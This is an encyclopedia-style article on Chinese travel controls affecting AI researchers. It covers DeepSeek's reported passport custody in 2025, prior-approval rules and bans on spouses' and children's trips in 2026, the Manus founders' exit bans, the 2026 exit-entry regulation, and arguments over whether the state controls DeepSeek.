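# Travel restrictions and passport controls on DeepSeek staff and Chinese AI researchers

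## The 2025 reports: passports at DeepSeek, advice against US travel, and Liang's absence from Paris

In 2025 and 2026, Chinese authorities and at least one Chinese AI company limited foreign travel by the people who build the country's most advanced AI models. The limits ranged from advice to avoid the United States to an employer keeping its researchers' passports. Most of what is publicly known about them comes from a few news reports based on unnamed sources. The earliest, in February 2025, concerned China's AI industry as a whole, and another in March concerned DeepSeek.

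DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers) that rivalled leading American systems at a much lower reported cost. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, comes from a village in Guangdong and studied engineering at Zhejiang University, according to a profile in Dawn. He also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Zhejiang that spun DeepSeek off as a separate company in 2023. In March 2025 Liang still controlled DeepSeek through the fund and was turning outside investors away (Nover, *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*). By July 2026 the company's backers included the internet group Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state fund for AI, though High-Flyer was still listed as the owner (Fortune, 2026).

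### Four forms of restriction

Coverage often confuses four measures that differ in who imposes them and what happens to people who ignore them.

The mildest restriction is travel advice, in which an official tells someone to avoid a destination and may also require them to report the trip. The traveller keeps their passport, and border officers have no order to stop them. But a founder whose company depends on official goodwill has good reason to comply.

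Under passport custody, an employer or an authority keeps a person's passport, so the person needs it released for each trip abroad. A private employer has no say over who crosses the border, but it can stop its staff from flying abroad by keeping their passports. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) described passport holds in China on academics, public employees and executives of state-owned enterprises going back years, but their use on the staff of a private AI company was new.

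Under a prior-approval rule, people must get permission from the authorities before travelling abroad, whoever holds their passports. An employer that holds its staff's passports can enforce such a rule without any change to border controls. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some staff of private AI firms now needed this permission.

An exit ban, the most severe of the four, is an official order that bars a named person from leaving China. Only the state can issue one, and it is enforced at the border even if the person has a valid passport. Foreigners can also be banned from leaving. The Nation Thailand reported that two decrees of April 2026 let authorities impose exit bans on employees of foreign companies whom they found to be involved in sanctions against China.

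The measures journalists described in early 2025 were travel advice and passport custody. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* later called passport surrender an exit ban in practice, applied informally and without judicial review. That fairly describes the effect on an engineer who wants to attend a conference, but it is misleading about the legal position, since an employer's order and a state order bind people in different ways.

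### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, a few weeks after R1 had made Liang famous. It was the third in a series of government summits on AI, after Britain's in 2023 and South Korea's in 2024. On 4 February the French president's office spoke of "talks" on hosting Liang, according to the AFP report *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025). Five days later the Associated Press reported that the organisers had invited both Liang and Elon Musk, and that it was unclear whether either would come, in a story Manila Bulletin ran as *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris* (2025).

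On the summit's second day, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPOST published *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025). The text below the headline supported only that he had been invited, and mentioned no speech, panel or meeting of his. On 28 February the Wall Street Journal reported that Liang had declined. The Journal's account is better supported, because nothing below TMTPOST's headline contradicts it.

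The reason he declined is much less clear. None of the outlets that covered the episode reported that officials had ordered him to stay away. The Journal mentioned his refusal in an article about official warnings against travel, and some summaries, such as the Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, presented it as a result of those warnings. Reuters was more careful. In a summary carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, it wrote only that Liang "declined an invitation", but it reported that a different, unnamed founder had cancelled a trip to the United States after instructions from Beijing. If the Journal's sources had said that Liang also received such instructions, the article would probably have made that its main example.

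Liang's habits could also explain his absence from Paris, without any travel restriction. He had kept an extremely low profile until 20 January 2025, when he spoke at a closed-door symposium with Premier Li Qiang, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. Before that he had given two interviews, both to the same Chinese outlet. He may have been skipping official events at home as well. On 13 February, two days after the Paris summit closed, Zhejiang's Communist Party secretary, Wang Hao, held a technology symposium with local firms that included Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree, but not DeepSeek. In *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), Trivium China guessed that the company had declined, perhaps because it accepted few invitations below the national level.

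China as a whole did not boycott the Paris summit. AFP had first named Ding Xuexiang as the vice-premier who would attend, but on 7 February the foreign ministry announced that another vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, would go as President Xi Jinping's special representative (Dang, *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*). Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended side events, recorded that two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, and that Baidu and Lenovo joined a French-led alliance on sustainable AI. This does not rule out advice aimed at a few top executives, since a company can sign a pledge without sending its founder to Paris.

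On 17 February, six days after the summit, Liang met Xi in Beijing. State television and the Xinhua news agency named only some of those present, but a social media account of the state-owned China Media Group confirmed that Liang attended, The Standard reported. The guests also included Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, according to Fortune's *Why Xi Jinping met with top leaders from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Meituan* (2025). Xi urged them to show a "sense of national duty" in developing technology, according to GZERO Media (2025).

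### The Wall Street Journal report

On 28 February 2025, the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers across the industry to avoid the United States. According to Timsina's (2025) summary for Reuters, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials feared that experts abroad would give away confidential information about China's progress in AI. They also feared that a foreign government would detain an executive and use that person as a bargaining chip in talks between Washington and Beijing.

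The fear of detention had a precedent in 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Her case also helps to explain why the guidance covered American allies as well as the United States, since a warning limited to American soil would not have protected her.

The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* cites two further worries from the Journal's article. Officials feared that American companies would obtain advanced technology through acquisitions or licensing deals, and that skilled people would move abroad permanently. These fears call for different remedies, because a debriefing after each trip might discourage researchers from talking too freely but would not stop them from staying abroad, and an acquisition or licensing deal does not require anyone to leave Hangzhou.

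Officials gave the guidance in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the home province of both Alibaba and DeepSeek. They advised executives at leading firms in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary. Those who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The Asia Business Daily, The Decoder and GZERO Media all noted that there was no outright ban.

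The travel advice came with a duty to report trips, which was its firmest part because it left little room for judgment. Executives could decide for themselves whether a trip was "absolutely necessary". Reporting also gives the state a record of who in the Chinese industry knows whom abroad, even when the trip goes ahead. Reuters mentioned no penalty for ignoring the advice or failing to report.

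The unnamed founder cancelled the American trip in 2024, before R1 existed. If the Journal's sources were right, officials were giving at least some of this advice before DeepSeek became famous, so R1 cannot have started it. DeepSeek's success may well have led officials to give the advice more widely or more firmly. The Journal's sources did not say when the practice began.

The Journal did not identify its sources, and neither government confirmed the story. The White House and China's State Council Information Office, the central government's press office, did not immediately respond to Reuters. On the day the article appeared, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, to strengthen national security, including in AI. The Standard included his remarks in the same story. They fit the mood the Journal described, but the quoted remarks did not mention travel.

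### The Information's report

About two weeks later, coverage turned from the industry to DeepSeek itself. In March 2025 Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information, an American technology news site, published an article headlined "DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded". It opened with two claims, each with its own sources.

Osawa and Liu wrote that, in recent weeks, DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some of the employees who develop its AI models to travel abroad freely. They attributed this to three people familiar with the company. The word "freely" leaves open the possibility that these employees could still travel with permission.

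Two other people told the reporters that Zhejiang's provincial authorities had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Many investors were interested at the time, and Nover noted that Tencent and Alibaba were among those that had tried to invest. Liang already had little interest in outside investors. He was wary of those linked to the government because he thought a tie to Beijing would make it harder for DeepSeek's models to win users abroad, according to sources cited in The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*.

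Neither claim proves the other, since Zhejiang officials could have screened investors while DeepSeek's management decided on its own to restrict travel. The same officials could also have been behind both. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear whether the company or the Chinese authorities had imposed the travel limits.

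The passport detail, which made the story famous, reached a wider public through summaries of The Information's article. Kylie Robison of The Verge wrote a short item that survives in a copy, The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*. Robison wrote that DeepSeek had taken the passports of some key employees to prevent leaks of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". She credited the quotation, and the three anonymous sources behind it, to The Information. Other outlets added that High-Flyer, the parent company, was holding the passports.

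The rationale covers both trade secrets, which a company owns and has commercial reasons to protect, and state secrets, which are the government's concern. An employer that gives both reasons may be acting for itself, for the state, or out of caution about what officials might later classify.

All of the passport coverage from March 2025 goes back to this one article and its handful of sources, so repetition by other outlets doesn't make the claim more reliable. In its favour, Osawa and Liu had three sources for the travel order and described them as close to the company.

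The Decoder reported that DeepSeek employed about 130 people at the time and High-Flyer about 200, and that nobody had established how many of them the restrictions covered. Since the order applied to only some of the model developers, it must have covered fewer than 130 people at DeepSeek, perhaps far fewer.

Neither DeepSeek nor the Zhejiang government has confirmed or denied the story in any of this coverage. When Bloomberg reported wider controls more than a year later, DeepSeek had still made no public comment by that evening, according to The Next Web. The profile in Dawn cites a source who said Beijing had instructed DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. If so, the company might have stayed quiet whether the story was right or wrong.

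### How retellings changed the story

Within days, other outlets were giving Beijing the main role. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first said that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, then said two paragraphs later that High-Flyer had done it. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* reconciled the two accounts by saying that High-Flyer had been "compelled" to store the documents. That may be true, but nobody had established it, and Osawa and Liu had attributed the travel order to company executives.

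The phrase "national treasure" changed in a similar way. Osawa and Liu had written that DeepSeek's sudden fame earned it "a status akin to national treasure", which was their own description of its standing in China. In the version published by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, Xi's administration had "labelled" the company a national treasure. Jain's *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers* went further and presented the status as a declaration by the state. A reader of either piece would reasonably conclude that DeepSeek held an official title and that the travel limits followed from it.

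NDTV also attributed the investor screening to "the Chinese government" rather than the province, and said the government now had a direct role in deciding who could invest. Osawa and Liu had reported that Zhejiang officials vetted people before a meeting, which does not establish that the officials could block an investment. NDTV presented the three anonymous sources as Robison's, although she had credited them to The Information, so one set of sources looked like two.

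Later coverage also overstated the Journal's earlier story. On 17 March, Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) described the advice to avoid the United States as a government ban on such visits. It also described DeepSeek's limit on free travel as a complete ban on leaving China. A reader who saw only this article would think that China had imposed two bans in three weeks, but the original reports described advice from officials and an order from an employer.

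Three later accounts got the dates wrong. Miller (2026), in *Beijing's Restrictive Measures on AI Talent Impact Global Tech Landscape*, dated the surrender of passports to July 2025, four months after The Information had reported it. AI Productivity's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for AI Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek* misdated the release of R1 to January 2026. The Next Web, writing in May 2026, placed the controls at DeepSeek "earlier this year". This last error is the most misleading about the policy, because it makes the wider controls of 2026 look like the second step of a crackdown only two months old, when they came fourteen months after the first reports about DeepSeek's passports.

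## The controls of 2026: prior approval, exit bans and families

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing sources, that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies to get permission before going abroad. The 2025 order at DeepSeek, by contrast, came from the company's executives.

### Permission before each trip

Officials have told some start-up founders, researchers and executives that they now need approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, described as people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples of the firms affected. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) carries the opening of the story, and ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carries the full text.

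China's older travel controls on nuclear scientists, academics and state executives mostly depend on the job, so a person can know about them before accepting it. Bloomberg's sources said officials were choosing AI workers for travel restrictions by their judged importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. A junior engineer who had worked out a valuable training method could therefore need permission to travel while the engineer's manager did not.

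Some AI engineers in the private sector already had to report their travel plans, though they didn't necessarily need approval. People who only have to report can leave once they have done so, unless officials act to stop them. If they need approval, officials can hold up the trip just by not answering.

Bloomberg could not determine how many people the rule covered, how senior they were, or which roles officials might add later. Its sources referred only to "relevant authorities", so it is unclear which agency keeps the list. Neither the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology nor the two companies responded to Bloomberg's questions. Bloomberg did not report whether Liang needed permission, or whether the DeepSeek engineers on the list were the ones who had given up their passports in 2025.

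As in 2025, a second-hand report soon made the measure sound harsher. In August the Globe and Mail wrote that Beijing had reportedly prevented senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, in an article that ChinaTechNews republished as *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that the engineers needed approval before travelling, and did not describe any refusals.

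### The Manus founders

The clearest case of China using exit bans on AI founders involves Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports for users. Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it recast itself as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta acquired the company on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion.

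In March 2026 the Chinese authorities summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and other managers, including the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. The authorities then stopped them from leaving China during an investigation into whether the sale had broken investment rules. The Financial Times reported this, according to Jornal Económico's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). An exit ban works only on someone inside the country, so it could apply to the head of a Singapore company only because Xiao had answered the summons.

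In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. By August the two companies were reversing the deal. Manus told users on 11 August that it would delete some of the data created since the acquisition. Manus's managers and former investors, including Tencent, were to buy the company back at a valuation close to what Meta had paid, but regulators still had to approve the plan.

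The Financial Times reported the same month that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. By 8 October the ban on Xiao was over and Manus had raised more than $500 million, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The headline names only Xiao. Ji's ban has probably ended too, but this is an inference from the August plan to lift the restriction on the founders generally. In early December Manus was quietly regrouping in Singapore, according to the Lianhe Zaobao column *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

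The timing suggests that the authorities used the ban to keep the people who could reverse the sale in China until they had done so. Letting Xiao return to Singapore would make little sense if the aim had been to keep the founders' knowledge in China. A DeepSeek researcher who needs approval to attend a conference, by contrast, has no deal to reverse, so the restriction has no obvious end.

Several outlets mention Manus and the approval rule together, but Bloomberg's sources said the two were not necessarily linked. The Journal had reported official warnings and a duty to report trips in February 2025, ten months before Meta bought Manus, so the worry about AI experts abroad is older than the deal. Officials may still have tightened the rules because of Manus.

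### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the approval rule now covered the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who needed government permission even for a short trip abroad. Officials had explained the wider restrictions to founders of well-known start-ups and heads of companies in strategic fields. Bloomberg's sources said Beijing planned to extend the controls to more people over time. Huang Hsin-hui summarised the report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk in *怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid everyone will run off to America?") (黃, 2026).

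The measures were not a complete travel ban for the executives or their relatives, and Bloomberg could not tell whether the families of everyone on the list needed approval. It had no evidence that the Manus affair directly caused the change.

An interview in Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) shows that the practice was uneven. An executive at a well-known Chinese maker of AI chips told the newspaper that staff with access to secrets, including the executive, had faced travel restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to go to Hong Kong. Their spouses and children could still travel, and the children could apply to study abroad as usual. The account comes from one unnamed person at one firm, but it is first-hand and does not depend on Bloomberg's sources.

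The stated aim was to keep key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. That explains the restrictions on engineers better than those on their children, who are unlikely to know anything secret. The restrictions on families are more plausibly meant to make sure that engineers come back, since few people will settle abroad if their family cannot follow. None of the officials in these reports gave that reason.

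### The 2026 exit-entry regulation

A new national regulation on leaving and entering China took effect two weeks before the report on families. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it on 22 July 2026, according to *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026). Xinhua published the Chinese text on 31 July in *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026). Most of the regulation's 19 articles concern other matters, such as visa agents and false documents, but Article 4 sets out three grounds on which officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving.

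| Ground for a ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the punishment ends |
| Illegal or criminal activity abroad that harms national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once a Chinese embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
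| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade and the like in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another relevant State Council department | No limit given |

The technology ground matters most for AI researchers, and it is looser than the other two. A ban on this ground requires only a possible danger to security and has no maximum length. It also does not require an earlier punishment, whereas a ban for document fraud can follow only after the authorities have detained the person. The department that orders a technology ban can therefore also decide whether a violation took place.

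The list of rules may also be open-ended. The Chinese text follows "export control" and "technology import and export" with *deng*, which can mean "and so on" or simply close a list. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, translates it as "or other regulations" in its English version, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

The technology ground is narrower in one respect, because only central departments can use it. Zhejiang's government could not use it against a DeepSeek engineer, but it could ban an engineer who lives in the province and has engaged in illegal activity abroad, even if that activity was not a crime.

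Existing trade rules determine much of what counts as a violation. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020), China's Export Control Law, covers sensitive goods, technologies, services and related technical data. It also covers giving a controlled item to a foreign organisation or person, so a Chinese citizen can break it without leaving China. The State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), the regulation on technology trade, covers transfers out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including patent licences, technical services and the transfer of technical secrets.

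An engineer who sent restricted model code to a foreign company could fall under either set of rules. Taking a holiday in Thailand transfers nothing, however much the engineer knows. A job abroad is harder to classify because the technology-trade regulation also covers "other" forms of transfer, and officials might argue that an engineer who joins an American laboratory brings protected methods to it.

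Under Article 6, the authority that orders a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. But it may withhold notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Almost any ban on the technology ground concerns security in some sense, so officials could use the exception often. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国出入境新规维护国安 明确多种限制出境情形* (2026) reported the worry that people would be stopped without ever having been told of the ban.

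Article 3 has received less attention but is important for ordinary trips. Travellers must give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave, and immigration officers may question them and ask for documents and electronic data. Officers may refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement. For example, they could refuse a researcher who described a job interview in California as a holiday.

### Whether any law requires permission

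Article 4 lets officials ban a particular person after a violation. It does not require anyone to ask permission before travelling. Bloomberg, however, described people who had to apply for each trip even though nobody accused them of breaking a rule. If that practice has a legal basis, it must be in older law.

The main candidate is the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013. Article 12 bars people from leaving China if they lack valid travel documents, are serving a criminal sentence, are criminal suspects, or are parties to an unfinished civil case and a court so decides. It also bars anyone who a State Council department decides may endanger national security and interests by leaving. This ground is preventive, so the person need not have done anything wrong, which makes it broader than the technology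 ground of 2026. It was also already available when the authorities stopped the Manus executives in March, six months before the new regulation took effect.

Article 12 also lets other laws and administrative regulations add grounds, so the State Council could create new ones. Qilu Evening News' *出入境新规来了，哪些人会被“拦住”？* described the 2026 grounds as made under authority granted by the law.

Under Article 12, a department can decide that a particular person may not leave the country if it concludes that the person might endanger national security. The article does not create a standing duty to apply for permission. A department therefore has a weak case if it claims that its power to ban an engineer from leaving also lets it approve the engineer's trips one at a time.

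The State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, comes closer because it requires people whose posts involve state secrets to get approval before going abroad. The authorities must refuse if the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. Restrictions can continue for a time after the person leaves the post. The law can reach private companies that do classified work, and it would explain the case of the chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao Daily. It would also cover DeepSeek's engineers if officials had classed their posts as involving state secrets.

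But the duty in that law comes with a person's post, whereas Bloomberg's sources described officials choosing people for their importance to the country. A researcher can be extremely valuable without handling any state secrets, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods and models. The law fits the families even less well, since an executive's child holds no post.

The Passport Law forbids any organisation or person to withhold a passport unlawfully. Courts, prosecutors, police and a few other state bodies may take the passport of someone involved in a case they are handling, but a hedge fund such as High-Flyer has no such power. High-Flyer could argue that its staff handed over their passports willingly, or that it was applying secrecy rules. Without consent or a secrecy rule, an employer that refused to return a passport would have a weak legal case.

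None of these laws clearly authorises officials to require prior approval for travel by a private employee who has broken no rule and does not work with state secrets. Officials may have classed more AI posts as involving state secrets than is publicly known. They may also be counting on few founders taking the state to court over a trip.

### The official defence and its critics

When the regulation took effect on 15 September, the National Immigration Administration denied that the rules would place extra restrictions on ordinary citizens or affect tourism, family visits, study or business travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online discussion, had given a similar assurance the week before, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China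 can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, also quoted an unnamed professor at China People's Police University. The professor said an exit ban on the technology ground requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, and criticised Western media for leaving out the violation. The Chinese text supports the professor's reading. *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, opened by describing a bar on citizens "deemed a potential threat" and mentioned violations only in a later paragraph.

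CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) interpreted Article 4 even more broadly. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, treated the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans on anyone who might threaten national security, even without a breach of export-control rules, and cited Manus as an example. That is too broad for Article 4, though it is a reasonable description of the security ground in the 2012 law. CISTEC also warned that Chinese officials could stop foreigners from leaving if they broke export-control law, which matters to Japanese firms with staff in China.

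The professor compared the Chinese rule with measures elsewhere. Australian authorities can ask for a passport to be refused or cancelled if they reasonably suspect that its holder would harm security, and the US State Department can refuse one to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage. These are fair comparisons for a ban on a named person, but not for a requirement that selected engineers at private firms ask the government before every foreign trip.

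The official assurances are least helpful on the approval rule. The immigration authority may be right that the regulation leaves normal business travel alone, but a DeepSeek researcher may still need permission to attend a conference, because that requirement does not come from the regulation. An official question-and-answer document, in a translation on the brokerage site Webull, listed people who go abroad and then illegally transfer technology among the problems behind the new rules. The approval rule applies even to people who are not suspected of illegal transfers.

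Shen Yu-chung of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles policy towards China, told reporters that the regulation would "legalise" border controls that previously had no legal basis and give officials more discretion. His government is in dispute with Beijing and was worried about Taiwanese technology workers on the mainland, but his point about discretion fits the regulation's lack of a time limit and its exception to the notice requirement. His claim that earlier controls had no legal basis is less convincing for security cases, which the 2012 law already covered.

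Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, was more cautious in his criticism. He argued to AFP that officials could define security and criminal activities vaguely, and that outsiders would learn how officials used their "wide remit" only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The Manus bans came before the regulation, so they cannot show how officials use it.

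Cases may be hard to find even if they exist. The Globe and Mail reported that China does not publicise exit bans and that people often discover one only when they try to travel. The Spanish-based rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing bans in 2025, after a tenfold rise in five years. That figure covers court decisions in general, not AI cases specifically. It would not include a commerce ministry order against an engineer, who under Article 6 might first hear of the order from a border officer.

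## Do the restrictions show that the state controls DeepSeek?

An American congressman called DeepSeek a Communist Party company three weeks before the first reports of travel restrictions. Those reports seemed to support the charge, because private firms don't normally need the state's permission to send an engineer to a conference. But the restrictions could also mean that the company and the government are both protecting valuable secrets, or that DeepSeek is doing what officials want without waiting for an order.

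### State direction through people

On this view, DeepSeek's private ownership matters little because officials control access to the engineers who know its methods and to Liang, who decides what it builds. Zhejiang officials were screening investors before letting them meet the company's leaders, and by May 2026 some staff needed official permission to go abroad. Officials with both powers can influence whom the company learns from and whose money it takes, even if they own no shares. The campaign group Human Rights in China came close to this view, writing that the approval rule "signals a new level of control over private industry" (HRIC 2026).

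The best-known accusations of state control rest on evidence other than the travel restrictions. On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House science office its proposals for a national AI plan. In them Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He argued that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, warned that the Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm, and compared the risk to that posed by Huawei. The passage does not mention travel, although the Wall Street Journal's article had appeared two weeks earlier.

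Lehane's arguments apply to any AI company in China, so they cannot show that the state controls DeepSeek more than it controls Alibaba. They also concern what the Party could do, and a company that has to be compelled still makes some of its own decisions. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, because it competes with DeepSeek. In the same document, it suggested that allied countries ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks.

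American lawmakers were also mostly concerned about DeepSeek's access to data. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) on 6 February, Representative LaHood called DeepSeek "a CCP company" and worried that it would obtain sensitive government and personal data. In April, Representative Obernolte grouped DeepSeek with other "CCP-controlled entities" while discussing the private information that AI agents will handle, according to The Washington Times (2025). In May, the Office of Senator Cassidy (2025) announced a bill to bar federal contractors from using DeepSeek in government work because Chinese law requires the company to share data.

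John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" on 16 April 2025, after both travel stories had appeared. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), has a finding headed "Foreign Control" that cites the Party links of DeepSeek's owner and its alignment with Xi's ideology, but not the travel restrictions.

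In a letter, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate claims by American officials that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Sen. Budd, Senate Colleagues Urge Secretary Lutnick to Probe DeepSeek AI's Connections*. If those claims are true, they are better evidence of closeness to the state than the passport controls are, though a company can supply a military that doesn't direct its research.

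None of these statements relies on the travel reports, so the same case could have been made even if every DeepSeek engineer had been free to travel abroad.

### Protection of valuable secrets

The restrictions may instead be an attempt to stop leaks, as they appear to be. DeepSeek was a small company whose methods had suddenly become valuable, and its executives gave the 2025 order. Rivals were already trying to hire its staff. In early 2025 *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Smith, reported that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had hired away a developer of V3, the model that preceded R1. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, had said he would love DeepSeek's engineers to "come work for us". The government had its own reason to keep such people at home, since Meng's arrest had shown that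 a foreign state could detain a Chinese executive. It could restrict their travel out of that fear without having any view on what the engineers should work on.

The poaching argument is weaker than it first appears, because holding staff passports protects DeepSeek only against employers abroad. The one departure Smith described was to Xiaomi, a Beijing company that an engineer can join without a passport.

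Smith called the evidence of state involvement in DeepSeek "flimsy" and said one meeting with Premier Li did not prove close ties. This is the clearest defence of DeepSeek's independence by a China specialist, but Smith wrote it before the travel reports. Later, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* interpreted the 2026 restrictions as a sign that Beijing treats technical talent as a strategic asset, and Fortune assumed they were meant to protect trade secrets. Both support the idea that China is guarding something valuable, but neither argues that DeepSeek remains free to run its own research.

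### Acting before the order

The third possibility is that nobody can separate company policy from official guidance, because a firm that depends on official goodwill will act before it receives an order. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) gives the most developed version of this argument, distinguishing compliance, in which firms follow rules to avoid penalties, from alignment, in which they anticipate the state's priorities to gain rewards.

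Sun describes a system of rewards backed by coercion. By law, a company must register its AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. Cities subsidise computing in ways that favour domestic chips. Hangzhou, for example, reimburses 30 percent of the cost for firms that use domestic computing infrastructure and 20 percent for others. Local governments also compete to go beyond what Beijing asks, as they did with pandemic controls. The exit bans on the Manus founders show how the state can act against firms that try to leave.

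Sun does not discuss DeepSeek's passports, but the argument extends to them easily. On this account, officials in Zhejiang tell founders that trips to America are unwise. DeepSeek's managers conclude that an engineer's defection would be a disaster for the company's standing, and they collect the passports without anyone in government having to ask. The Next Web similarly wrote in May 2026 that firms sometimes presented passport surrender as company policy and sometimes as official guidance, with little practical difference between the two.

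The incentives Sun describes only partly applied to DeepSeek in early 2025. High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek's research, so subsidies mattered less to DeepSeek than to most start-ups. The registration rule did matter, because DeepSeek offered a chatbot to the Chinese public. Sun's theory is also hard to disprove, because it can explain restrictions by the company as anticipation of what officials want, and intervention by officials as the enforcement that backs up the incentives. A firm that ignored a clear official preference without consequences would be evidence against it.

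### Who gave the order

The evidence suggests that the company itself was behind the 2025 travel order, since all three of The Information's sources on the order attributed it to executives. DeepSeek also went further than the known advice. The advice that the Journal described concerned the United States and its allies, but engineers without passports can't travel to any foreign country. A company would do this if it feared losing staff to any foreign employer, or if it wanted to be certain of satisfying officials. Executives who were simply passing the advice on would be less likely to do so, although they may have received a stricter instruction that no journalist has found.

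Bloomberg's sources attributed the 2026 approval rule to government agencies. If they were right, the state was giving orders itself by then, but that does not show that it gave the earlier order.

An instruction from Zhejiang officials, dated before the executives collected the passports, would show that the state was behind the 2025 order. A message in which managers proposed the measure themselves, say after a foreign laboratory approached one of their engineers, would suggest that the company acted out of its own fear of leaks. Showing that DeepSeek was anticipating officials' wishes would require a message in which managers discussed what the authorities might want.

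### Whether DeepSeek could have refused

Smith asked whether Liang could "deftly say no" if the state wanted to make DeepSeek a national champion. Huawei managed something similar. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, politely declined more state loans after a vice-premier's visit in 1996 because he feared Huawei would become a sluggish state enterprise. In 2002 the company committed to a 3G technology and spent 6 billion yuan on the research, while the state kept delaying the networks that would use it.

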